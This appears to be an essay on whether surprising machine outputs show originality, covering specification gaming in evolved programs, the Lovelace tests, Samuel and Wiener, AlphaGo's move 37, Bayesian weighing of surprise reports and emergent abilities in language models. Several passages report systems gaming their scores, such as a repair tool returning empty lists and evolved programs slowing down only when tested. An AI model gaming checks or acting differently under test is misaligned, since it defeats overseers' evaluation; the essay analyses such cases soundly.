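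Even a program's developers may not know about such an error. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert. The player found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without starting the next. The game then kept awarding points, which raised the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers had never heard of the bug, though they had worked on a different version.

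Sometimes an error creates the problem a program faces but not the program's solution. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen noticed that a simulated robot arm was taking five times as long as before to evolve. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. The arm reached them by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. Repairing the motor would make this trick unnecessary, but nothing suggests that the trick relied on faulty physics. Makers should therefore ask whether correcting an error makes the solution impossible or only unnecessary.

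### Goals that a machine met literally

Lehman and colleagues think that badly stated goals are probably the most common source of surprise in digital evolution. In 1994, for example, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them on their average speed along the ground over ten seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. He stopped this by letting each creature settle before he began measuring.

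One can often tell a bad goal from a coding error by asking whether the behaviour would work outside the simulation. A real tower would also move fast as it fell, so Sims's physics was sound and his scoring rule was at fault. When he scored creatures on jumping, some knocked two corners of their bodies together and shot into the air. No real body could do that, and a bug in the collision code caused it.

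GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, met its goals just as literally. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

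The remedy is to restate the goal and run the program again, but a better score doesn't show that the new goal is right. Peter Krcah scored creatures on how high their centre of gravity rose, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. Some scores improved almost tenfold, and he might have reported a great advance in jumping if he hadn't watched those creatures. Each was a long pole with a heavy head, which toppled head-first and swung its foot into the air.

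Charles Ofria needed three attempts to close a similar loophole. He was studying small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rates held steady for a while, then started to rise. Ofria had been using the same inputs in every test, and some mutants stopped copying when they received those inputs. He varied the inputs, but then programs evolved that performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some passed the test. He succeeded by tracking copying rates down each line of descent.

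Among Ofria's programs, mutants that happened to slow down during the test survived, and the others did not. This required no knowledge of the test, so we need not say that the programs hid their ability. Lehman and colleagues compare digital evolution to lawyers who find loopholes, whom people often call creative. The comparison fits the results, but a lawyer knows what a law is for, whereas GenProg used only a count of the tests each program passed. Calling GenProg original for the empty list means crediting it with solving a problem that nobody meant to set.

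### Consequences that nobody had worked out

A surprising result may be correct and do what its makers wanted. Lehman and colleagues point out that nobody can predict what many programs will output without running them. Even a faultless program can therefore surprise its author.

Programmers can check a surprising result by verifying it independently. Babak Hodjat used digital evolution to find rules for choosing which of several input signals to pass on. He and his colleagues thought some of the solutions had too few rules to work, and they suspected an error in the scoring. But when they tested every possible case, the solutions were right each time. The software evaluated rules in a fixed order, and the solutions relied on that order to work with fewer rules. Hodjat's team had built the ordering, or at least chosen to use it, but had not foreseen this effect.

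Makers should also vary the conditions. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved programs to follow a trail of nutrients without being able to sense where it ended. The researchers thought the best possible program would take one step too many and incur a small penalty. But one program got a perfect score because it had evolved a step counter that stopped it after a fixed number of steps. The solution is elegant, but the count would be wrong for a trail of a different length.

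### What a search finds

A program that searches generates many candidates and keeps those that pass some test. Every result also follows from the rules, but the makers' contribution is easier to divide up because we can ask separately who supplied the starting material, the ways of changing it, and the test.

The Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s, searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's work on the foundations of mathematics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it proved 38 of the first 51. Its makers had built it to prove theorems, but they had not expected it to improve on the book. It found a shorter proof of theorem 2.85 than Whitehead and Russell's. (The theorem says that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r.) The program worked backwards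 from the theorem, looking for earlier results that would imply it.

A logician can check each step of such a proof, so a bug did not cause this surprise. On Lovelace's view, the credit belongs to Newell, Shaw and Simon, who supplied the search methods, and to Whitehead and Russell, who supplied the axioms. Under Turing's 1951 rule, the machine originated the proof because the proof was interesting and nobody had anticipated it. The two sides can agree on how the proof was produced and still disagree about who deserves the credit.

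In a 2015 project, Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. Their program sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and searched for the fastest gait for each combination. The researchers assumed the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the program found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

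This gait was useful to the team, though one could call it a loophole because the rule counted feet and not elbows. The team wanted a large stock of gaits for a damaged robot to fall back on, and a robot with six useless feet could use this one. Sims's falling towers, by contrast, were no use for studying how creatures move. Whether a literal success is a loophole or a solution depends on what the makers wanted it for, so we can't tell from the scoring rule alone.

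A search may also favour one kind of answer because there are more ways to reach it. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots that drove towards a light, and wondered whether they would get the textbook design, which steers with small corrections. Many of their robots spun their way to the light instead. A very large share of the possible designs spun, and only a tiny share had the delicate balance that the textbook design needed. The spinning robots also worked better at high speeds and got stuck in corners less often.

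Douglas Lenat's program AM (1976) searched for interesting mathematical ideas. Lenat gave it about a hundred basic concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules of thumb for changing concepts and judging which to pursue. AM arrived at multiplication, prime numbers and the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew all of these, but Lenat was surprised when AM picked out numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. He later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them decades before.

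In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's description of AM with the details of the program and argued that Lenat had supplied much of the result himself. Some of the rules looked as if he had designed them to lead to particular discoveries, including the crucial step from sets to numbers. He could also steer the program while it ran. A good way to test this criticism is to remove a suspicious rule and see whether the program still makes the discovery. The criticism is strongest for discoveries Lenat already knew about, because he could have written rules that led to them, and weaker for the numbers with many divisors, which he did not have in mind.

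### Learning from data, and Samuel's draughts program

If a machine learned something from data, changing the data should change its behaviour. Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn by trial which objects were food and which were poison. Some scored very well even though they had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing whatever had happened last time. This stopped working once the researchers randomised the order.

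Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program in the 1950s that learned to play draughts well enough to beat him. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes how such a program learns. The program scores each possible move on a weighted set of factors, such as the pieces won and how freely the remaining pieces can move. From time to time it stops playing, examines past games and works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses.

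Suppose one move wins a piece but loses three points of mobility, while another wins no piece but gains one point of mobility. If a piece counts 5 and a point of mobility counts 1, the program scores the moves at 2 and 1, and takes the piece. If it learns from past games to count a piece as only 2, the scores become −1 and 1, and it makes the other move. The programmer chose both factors but never told the program to pass up the piece.

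Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs were clearly better than the people who had programmed them. He granted that they could consider only the factors people had given them, but he thought they showed originality in their tactics and in how they weighted those factors. He concluded that machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and he rejected the popular idea that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

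Samuel, whose program was the best evidence for this, replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. In the passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he defended nearly the same idea that Wiener had rejected. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, and that barring a rare malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think human will is an illusion.

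They disagreed partly because "put in" has two meanings. In one sense, Samuel put in every move his program made, because each move followed from its instructions and its past games. But in that sense Euclid also put in every later theorem of geometry. If "put in" means that the programmer knew the result, Samuel was wrong, since he could not have listed his program's winning moves beforehand. His two alternatives are also not the only ones, because one can believe that a machine produces results its programmer did not know without believing that it has a will.

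Wiener's evidence also needs a check that he did not describe, because a program can beat its programmer just by calculating further ahead, without having learned anything. Someone could restore the program's original weights and play it again. If the program still won, its speed would be enough to explain the victory. If it lost, the learned weights would have made the difference, and it would be fairest to credit Samuel with the factors and the learning method, but not the particular weights.

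Wiener and Samuel both blamed people when the goals given to machines led to bad results. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that fills up with bottles nobody will buy and bankrupts its owner. Twenty-one years later, Samuel (1981) was still complaining that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Yet the factory illustrates a human failing, so Samuel could have used the example himself. He never doubted that machines would become more capable, and he expected them to take over many tasks that people had thought only humans could do.

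### Move 37

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played move 37 in March 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators expected a more conventional move, and some at first thought this one was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. The move was legal, and experts who studied it afterwards found merit in it, so a bug or a badly stated goal is a poor explanation for the surprise.

That leaves search and learning. AlphaGo had learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. DeepMind's David Silver reported that the program estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000, so imitating people can't explain the choice. AlphaGo's self-play training and its search ahead must have outweighed what it had learned from human games.

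Delacroix's objection that the move was only one of many the rules allow has the same weakness as Samuel's "put in". Players had known the rules for centuries without knowing that this move was good. Samuel would presumably have credited DeepMind's programmers, and Wiener would have credited the machine. The programmers can reasonably claim credit for the method, but none of them could have predicted the machine's next move against Lee Sedol.

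### Are surprises only bugs?

A reader may conclude from the falling towers and the empty list that every surprise is a bug nobody has found yet. On this view, if a program does something other than what its programmers intended, the code, the goal or the hardware must be wrong, and correcting the mistake will remove the surprise. The surprise would then be evidence of human error and would show no originality in the machine.

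For programs that search, there is a further reason to suspect a mistake. Suppose that only one candidate in 10,000 exploits an error in the scoring, but that any candidate which does so beats all the honest ones. If a program tries 50,000 candidates independently, the chance that at least one exploits the error is

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

The winning candidate will almost certainly be one that exploits an error, even though very few candidates do. Digital evolution makes this worse because it copies the winner into the next generation. Feldt was therefore right to suspect his perfect landings, and anyone whose program suddenly does far better than expected should first look for an error.

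But some surprises remain after every error in the machine has been corrected. Hodjat's team tested their compact solutions on every possible case, and a logician can check the short proof of theorem 2.85 line by line. The spinning robots worked on real hardware, in some respects better than the textbook design. Samuel's program improved, as it was meant to. In these cases only the makers' expectation was wrong, and correcting it, even if one calls it a bug, would not change the machine.

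| Cause | Check | What it shows about the machine |
|---|---|---|
| False or garbled report | Find the original record of what the machine did | Nothing |
| Hardware fault or quirk | Repeat the run, then try a second machine | How that particular machine behaves |
| Coding error | Correct the error and run it again | That it can exploit the error, but not that it can do the intended task |
| Badly stated goal | Watch the behaviour, restate the goal and run it again | That it can meet the goal as written |
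| Consequence nobody had worked out | Verify the result independently and vary the conditions | That its rules lead further than the makers saw |
| Search | Find out who supplied the starting material, the changes and the test; remove suspicious rules | That it can find good answers nobody gave it, by a standard that people may have supplied |
| Learning from data | Change the data, or restore the untrained version | That it acquired something its makers did not write, which may be a shortcut or someone else's idea |

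## Asking whether the makers can explain the result

After ruling out faults and loopholes, a machine's makers may still be unable to explain how it got its result. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) proposed replacing Turing's test with one based on this inability. They named it after Lovelace because, in their reading, she thought we should believe that computers have minds only when they originate things.

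Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, restates the conditions. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if and only if:

1. It produces some output.
2. The output comes from processes that the machine can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. The machine's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced the output.

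With the words "or someone" in the last condition, a machine cannot pass merely because its designer was forgetful or lazy. Turing was surprised when he got a voltage wrong, but anyone who knew what he knew could have explained the result.

### Why surprise was not enough

Bringsjord and his colleagues called Turing's reply to Lovelace "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They agreed that computers do things we don't intend, but attributed this to our own lack of intelligence or care, or to rare hardware errors. They concluded that Turing had relied on a superficial kind of surprise.

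tra38 (2015), in *The Lovelace Test Responds*, a blog post, quotes their main example. A robot assembling a Toyota Camry fixes the spare tyre to the bumper by mistake, because of a hardware error or a bug. Some designers happen to see this as the first step towards a car that is half saloon and half sport utility vehicle. Bringsjord and his colleagues say that we would not credit the robot with originating a new car. The blogger asks who should get the credit instead, since the designers didn't think of the idea and the programmers only made a mistake. The designers seem the best answer, because they recognised that the misplaced tyre was worth keeping. Alexander Fleming similarly gets the credit for discovering penicillin, although the mould reached his dish by accident.

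The charge of superficiality fits Turing's voltage example but not everything he said. In 1951 he required the unexpected result to be interesting, and he had already pointed out that the teacher of a learning machine may not know what is happening inside it. The Lovelace Test formally requires much the same ignorance on the part of a machine's makers.

The test also depends on whether programmers can explain a result afterwards, rather than on whether they expected it. Marks takes this approach in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test* (2022), where he accepts that programs often give unexpected results. This is an improvement, since a programmer who is surprised by a result may soon find its cause.

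The three conditions still let in some odd cases. A hardware fluke fails the second condition, but a software bug usually repeats, so it passes until somebody finds it. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit worked reliably on its own chip, but he could only partly explain why it needed components that were not connected to it. If a partial explanation isn't enough to fail it, the circuit passes, although few people would call it creative. As Riedl states them, the conditions don't require the output to be any good.

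Bringsjord has since added that requirement. In the Mind Matters interview *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), he asked for a remarkable work that nothing earlier anticipated, such as Proust's prose. Everyone who knows the system, including its engineers, must also examine it in detail and swear that they have "no clue" how it produced the work.

### A story about betrayal

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a story-writing program, BRUTUS. MIT Technology Review's *Chess is Too Easy* (1998) described it as writing short tales of betrayal, self-deception and evil. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa reviewed their book about the program, *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity*, and found the stories intriguing and the English correct.

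Suppose BRUTUS prints a story in which a professor promises to support a student and then betrays him. The program meets the first condition because it has produced an output, and the second because it could produce the story again from the same settings. It fails the third because its makers designed it in levels, using logic and no neural networks, and can trace the story back through those levels to rules they wrote. It would still fail even if the story astonished a reader who knew nothing about those rules.

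The program's makers aimed only to "craft the appearance of creativity from suitably configured computation" (Grand Text Auto, 2008). They believed that human literary creativity is beyond computation, though their arguments against thinking machines did not convince de Sousa.

A simpler program fails for the same reason. In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord imagines one that stores a sonnet its programmer typed in and prints it at a suitable point in the conversation. The person chatting with it may be impressed, but the developers know where the sonnet came from.

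### Does nothing pass, or everything?

Riedl reports the objection that no machine can pass the test, because anyone with the resources to build a machine could also explain its output, given enough time. He thinks this applies even to systems that learn, because people can work out what data the systems would have needed to produce the output.

The opposite objection is that large neural networks pass the Lovelace Test all the time. A language model can write stories on demand, and its makers can't explain why it produced one ending rather than another. If that is enough to pass, even a chatbot's most routine or badly written story passes.

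These objections use "explain" in different senses. In principle, the makers of a language model can record every step it takes. LLaMa-3.1 does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 405 billion adjustable numbers, or about 810 billion operations, to write each word or piece of a word. A person checking one operation a second would need about 26,000 years to check a single word. She would then know that the arithmetic was right, but she probably still couldn't explain why the model had the heroine forgive her brother.

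| Meaning of "explain" | BRUTUS's story | A language model's story | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every step of the computation | Makers can | Makers can, with full records | No program passes |
| Describe how people built and trained the machine | Makers can | Makers can | No program passes |
| Predict the output beforehand | Makers often can't | Makers usually can't | The test measures only surprise |
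| Say what in the program or its training produced this feature, and predict what changing it would do | Makers can | Makers usually can't at present | Some outputs pass |

Only the last meaning avoids both objections. It also fits how people ordinarily explain things. A mechanic who says a car stalls because its fuel filter is blocked expects the car to run once she replaces the filter, and she doesn't have to describe how every drop of petrol moves.

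Learned behaviour can also have an explanation of this kind. Ellefsen and colleagues could explain their food-and-poison networks in a sentence, and the explanation correctly implied that the networks would fail once the order was random. So an output doesn't pass merely because a neural network produced it.

On this meaning, however, a pass may be temporary. A story that nobody can explain this year may have a good explanation next year, as researchers learn more about how language models work internally. The story and the model would be the same, so whether the machine passes depends on the state of research as well as on the machine.

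### How Bringsjord treats machines that learn

Bringsjord knows that defenders of neural networks can use his complaint about "black boxes" against him, and he has given several replies. In the second half of the 2020 Mind Matters interview, he said that we may not know how a network learned to keep a car in its lane, but we know the task it learned, which is extremely simple. He similarly argued that playing Go well is not a creative task, however mysterious AlphaGo's moves look, because a perfect strategy for the game exists.

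That argument works for lane-keeping, but elsewhere it rules out too much. Knowing that a perfect strategy exists is different from having one. By the same reasoning, proving a theorem would not be creative either, because a simple program could check every possible proof in order of length and eventually find one for any provable theorem. Yet Bringsjord names the frontiers of mathematics as a field where success would impress him. He could reply that he means inventing new axioms, which he discusses elsewhere in the 2022 interview, but then most of the work we admire mathematicians for would not count.

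He also said in 2022 that AlphaGo's engineers knew exactly what they were doing and that it would work. But his comparison with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, shows that they could not explain move 37 the way Deep Blue's engineers could explain an improvement in its play. Deep Blue had trouble judging the safety of its king, so its engineers consulted the chess master Joel Benjamin and added the knowledge it lacked. That addition explained why it later protected its king better. AlphaGo's engineers could cite their training method, but none of them had added anything about move 37.

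Bringsjord's broader reply is that engineers set up the learning process and know what data went into it. This explains how people built and trained the machine. It is true of every language model, so no output could be evidence against it. It is also a poor explanation of any particular story. A biographer might know every book Proust read and still be unable to say how he came to write a given page.

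In 2020 Bringsjord said he would update the test for machine learning by replacing the developers with an "ideal observer" who fully understands everything that went into the system. A machine would pass if even this observer could not explain its output. That solves the problem of the lazy or overworked developer, but such an observer could follow every step of any computation. If following the steps counts as explaining, no ordinary computer program can pass, however good the novels it writes. Bringsjord's prediction that AI will never pass would then follow from the test's rules, and we would learn nothing about AI if the prediction came true.

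His more specific predictions have done badly. In the 2022 interview, which came out within weeks of ChatGPT's release, he said that a machine could "absolutely not" turn a given sentence into a coherent 500-word story, except perhaps by plagiarism. He also said it had no chance of solving a problem in which two boys, one with three apples and one with five, want to know how many more they need to reach the seventh prime number (17, so they need nine). Language models now do both routinely, and AI has proved open conjectures in mathematics. These successes refute his claims about what machines can do, but they don't show that the models pass his test, which also depends on what their makers can explain.

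### Lovelace 2.0

Riedl dropped the requirement that the makers be unable to explain the result. He thought the original test lacked clear or measurable parameters, as R&D World reported, so he designed one that a judge can score from the output alone. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and a set of constraints in ordinary language. The machine passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the work is of the right type and meets the constraints. A referee who is an expert on that type of work can veto any task that would be unrealistic for an average person.

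Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens abduct the boy and the girl has to save the world with the help of a talking cat. The story needn't be any better than an unskilled person could write. The constraints are meant to make copying useless. If an evaluator picks ten constraints, each from a hundred possibilities, there are 10^20 combinations, and nobody could have stored a story for each in advance.

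To compare machines, each evaluator sets a series of tasks, the first with one constraint, the next with two, and so on, until the machine fails. The score is the average over all the evaluators:

score = (n₁ + n₂ + … ) ÷ number of evaluators

Riedl calls his score the mean number of challenges passed, but the formula averages *n*, the number of the first task the machine fails, so the score is one too high. If a machine fails the fourth task from one evaluator, the sixth from another and the eighth from a third, the formula gives (4 + 6 + 8) ÷ 3 = 6, although the machine passed 3, 5 and 7 tasks, an average of 5. The slip doesn't affect comparisons between machines, since it adds one to every score.

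The choice of constraints matters more. "Include a cat" is much easier than "make the first letters of the sentences spell the cat's name", but each counts as one constraint. Riedl accepted that measuring difficulty would need further work. Stopping at the first failure also heavily rewards reliability. A machine with a 90% chance of success at each task would pass nine tasks on average before failing, while one with a 99% chance would pass 99.

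*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, called the 2001 test "rather abstract" and noted that Lovelace 2.0 requires a lot of human work. Lovelace 2.0 also has no pass mark, so anyone forecasting when a machine will pass it must first choose a score.

Riedl wrote in 2014 that no existing story generator could pass, mainly because most of them needed people to describe the story's world. Language models don't need those descriptions, and they can now easily write a story with lovers, aliens and a talking cat.

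Riedl's test also involves surprise, but the judge's rather than the programmer's. A sceptical judge picks constraints that she expects the machine to fail, so she should be surprised if it succeeds. Her surprise is better evidence than Turing's because she committed to an expectation before seeing the result. However, it is only evidence of the machine's competence and doesn't settle who deserves credit for the story.

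### Applying the tests to language models

Robert Marks, who has long promoted the original test, applied it to language models in a podcast from Mind Matters (2025), a site that champions human exceptionalism. He said the test was getting harder to apply because people now receive outputs they don't understand and are tempted to call them creative. He said they would have to go back and look before making that claim. This is good advice, since a striking line may be in the training data. But searching billions of pages for a source is far harder than reading the rules of BRUTUS, and finding nothing shows only that the line is probably not a copy.

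Marks also words the test differently, asking for output beyond the programmer's "explanation or intent." Adding intent could make the test much easier to pass. Karl Sims did not intend his simulated creatures to fall over instead of walking, but he could explain exactly why they did.

*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) keeps the name but asks instead whether people can recognise and esteem art made by AI. Whether they can recognise it is closer to Turing's question than to Bringsjord's, because a painting could fool every visitor to a gallery even if the program's makers understood perfectly how it was produced.

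*Against Machine Originality* defends Lovelace's view against the example of ChatGPT. It argues that machine learning always derives from structures that people supplied, so apparent originality is an extension of human design. But Turing's reply to Lovelace applies to this argument, since people's original work also grows out of what others taught them. The argument needs another reason to treat machines differently. That reason can't be that the makers can explain the output, because they currently mostly can't.

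In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) judge AI agents from a functionalist perspective, which is roughly about what a system does, and an ontological one, which is roughly about what it is. They observe that verdicts depend heavily on the definition, the method of evaluation and the use in question. The Lovelace tests support this. A language model can do well on Riedl's version and can pass or fail Bringsjord's depending on what "explain" means, but it has no chance of passing the version with the ideal observer.

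### Can ignorance be evidence?

The best argument for counting developers' ignorance as evidence is that it can help rule out shortcuts. If a program had stored its sonnet or filled in a template, its developers would probably find out when they looked. When capable people with full access search hard for such a shortcut and fail, it becomes less likely that there is one. Their ignorance is informative only if they have searched, just as a doctor's failure to find a cause is informative only if she has run the usual tests.

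In *The Epistemic Limitation Criterion of Machine Intelligence*, Cao goes further and argues that we can attribute intelligence to a machine only if our knowledge of its workings is limited. He points to two thought experiments in which readers deny that a system is intelligent. One is Block's machine that looks up every reply in a table. The other is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. In both, the reader can see exactly how the system works. Cao suggests that when we can't see this, we have to explain a machine's behaviour as we would a person's.

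These examples don't show whether readers deny intelligence because they know how the system works or because what they know about it is unimpressive. Finding a lookup table would be disappointing in any system. But if we opened up a machine and found that it compared several endings, detected that one contradicted an earlier chapter and rewrote that chapter, we would know more about how it works and might well think better of it.

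The best argument against counting the makers' ignorance as a sign of originality comes from one of Bringsjord's own comparisons. He says that no neuroscientist can explain how John Updike came to write a particular page of *The Witches of Eastwick*. If one could in a hundred years, Updike would still get credit for the page, so being inexplicable can't be what made him original. Thompson's circuit shows that being inexplicable isn't enough to make a machine original either.

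The case against relying on the makers' ignorance is stronger when the question is whether a machine originated something. Their failure to explain a result can help rule out dull explanations only if they have searched thoroughly, and even then it can't show which of the remaining explanations is right. The model may have combined ideas in a new way or copied a source that nobody found. To find out which, the makers need to learn more about how it produced the result, but if they succeed, the machine will no longer pass the Lovelace Test, which requires that they be unable to explain the result.

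## How far a report of surprise should change one's mind

Suppose a company reports that its new program did something nobody there expected. A reader who gives the program a 10% chance of understanding what it does wants to know how far to raise that figure. It depends on how often such reports would appear if the program understood, and how often they would appear if it didn't. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

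likelihood ratio = probability of the report if the claim is true ÷ probability of the report if the claim is false

The reader turns her 10% into odds of 1 to 9, multiplies by the ratio, and turns the result back into a percentage. If the ratio is 1, her estimate stays at 10%.

### A bare report and a checked one

Programs of every kind surprise people, so a bare report of surprise might be 60% likely if the program understands and 50% likely if it doesn't. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the probabilities. Their ratio is 1.2, so someone who began with a 10% belief that the program understands, or odds of 1 to 9, would move to odds of 1.2 to 9, or about 12%.

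Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such programs, the 100 that understand produce 60 reports of surprise and the other 900 produce 450. Only 60 of the 510 reports come from programs that understand.

Suppose the company has looked for bugs, searched the training data for a source and repeated the run to rule out luck, and the result is still surprising. A report of that result might be 40% likely if the program understands and 2% likely if it doesn't. The ratio is 20, and her belief rises to about 69%. Out of the same 1,000 programs, 40 that understand and 18 that don't would produce such a report.

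A checked report of surprise is much better evidence of understanding than an unchecked one, because the checks remove nearly all the reports that come from programs without understanding. This is true even though the checks also remove some reports that come from programs that understand.

The 2% is therefore the figure to argue about. If the checks were careless and the true figure is 10%, the ratio falls to 4 and her belief rises only to 31%. The figure also depends on what "understands" means. A program might rarely give apt answers to new questions without understanding in the behavioural sense, but it might often give them without the inner workings that other people require for understanding.

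Two readers can accept the same likelihood ratio and still disagree. With a ratio of 20, someone who began at a probability of 1% ends at 17%, and someone who began at 50% ends at 95%.

### Whose expectations failed?

A person's surprise is primarily evidence about what that person expected. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. According to SoylentNews, GPT-5 had found published work that Bloom had missed. The announcement was evidence that the model could search the literature well, but not that it could solve the problems.

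An OpenAI model did settle a well-known Erdős problem seven months later. The first report still wasn't good evidence, because a model that could only search would have prompted the same report.

Even a correct result surprises some people and not others. In July 2026 a model from the AI company Anthropic found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for almost 90 years. Many were amazed. But The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who said this was exactly what he would expect AI to be able to do, because checking large numbers of polynomials is hard for people but not for machines.

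Forecasters disagreed even more about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, collects earlier forecasts. The forecast on Metaculus was for a proof in about 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the announcement. Claude, asked about a 40-day window, had put the chance at 0.05%. But Matt Schwartz had bet in December 2024 that a proof would come by the end of 2026, and won $200.

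Mowshowitz remarks that anyone who expected the proof in 2026 should not change their mind much on getting it. A small calculation shows why. Suppose Hana and Piotr agree that a proof this year would leave them 70% sure that AI can originate mathematics, and that no proof would leave them 30% sure. Hana gives the proof a 90% chance and Piotr gives it 10%. Before anything happens, their beliefs should be:

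- Hana: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%
- Piotr: 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 30% = 34%

When the proof appears, both move to 70%, a change of 36 points for Piotr and only 4 for Hana. Piotr's astonishment comes from his earlier forecast, so Hana shouldn't count it as extra evidence.

A single fault in a person's forecasting can also cause many surprises. Ten independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would have a combined ratio of 6.2, enough to raise a 10% belief to 41%. But if all ten come from one programmer who works out his expectations in a hurry, as Turing said he did, his haste may explain them all, in which case they are little stronger as evidence than one report.

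### The surprises that nobody reports

People rarely announce that a program did what they expected. Suppose 200 people try the same program, and each has the 2% chance from the earlier example of getting a surprise that survives the checks even though the program understands nothing. The chance that at least one of them gets such a surprise is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

If the program does understand, and each person has a 40% chance of being surprised, at least one surprise is almost certain. So a reader who hears only that somebody was surprised should use a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, not 20, and her 10% belief should barely change.

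She can recover most of the lost evidence by finding out how many people tried. About 80 of the 200 should have been surprised if there was understanding, and about four if there wasn't. She can't learn how many tried from a collection of striking anecdotes like the one Lehman and colleagues made.

A researcher can get a similar benefit alone by announcing one test in advance and reporting the result whatever it is.

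### Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

The makers of language models often report surprise at what a larger model can do. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) wrote that a model's overall loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls so smoothly as computation, data and model size increase that developers can forecast it with a simple formula. But they also wrote that a model's performance on a particular task can jump without warning.

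Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example is adding three-digit numbers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion adjustable numbers were right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the full version, with 175 billion, was right 80%. They compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while average performance hardly changes.

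They also pointed out that an ability may go unnoticed until someone types a question that calls for it. The surprise then comes when someone asks the question, though the model may have had the ability since its training.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. The paper lists dozens of cases. One is telling which sense of a word a sentence uses. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing at this, and its makers suspected its design or training. Google's PaLM, which had broadly the same design, later beat guessing once it had 540 billion adjustable numbers. The suspicion of GPT-3's makers was wrong, so this surprise corrected a specific belief about how such models improve.

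### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*. The model gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵ if the digits are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is only roughly true.

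| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% | 3.75 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 75% | 24% | 1.25 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but a researcher who credits only perfect answers sees almost no improvement in the first two rows and then a leap. A small test exaggerates this, because on 100 questions the model in the top row would get a total score of zero about nine times in ten and seem to have no ability.

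Multiple-choice tests can produce the same effect. If a model must choose between two options and its probability for the right one rises from 49% to 51%, its score on that question goes from zero to full marks.

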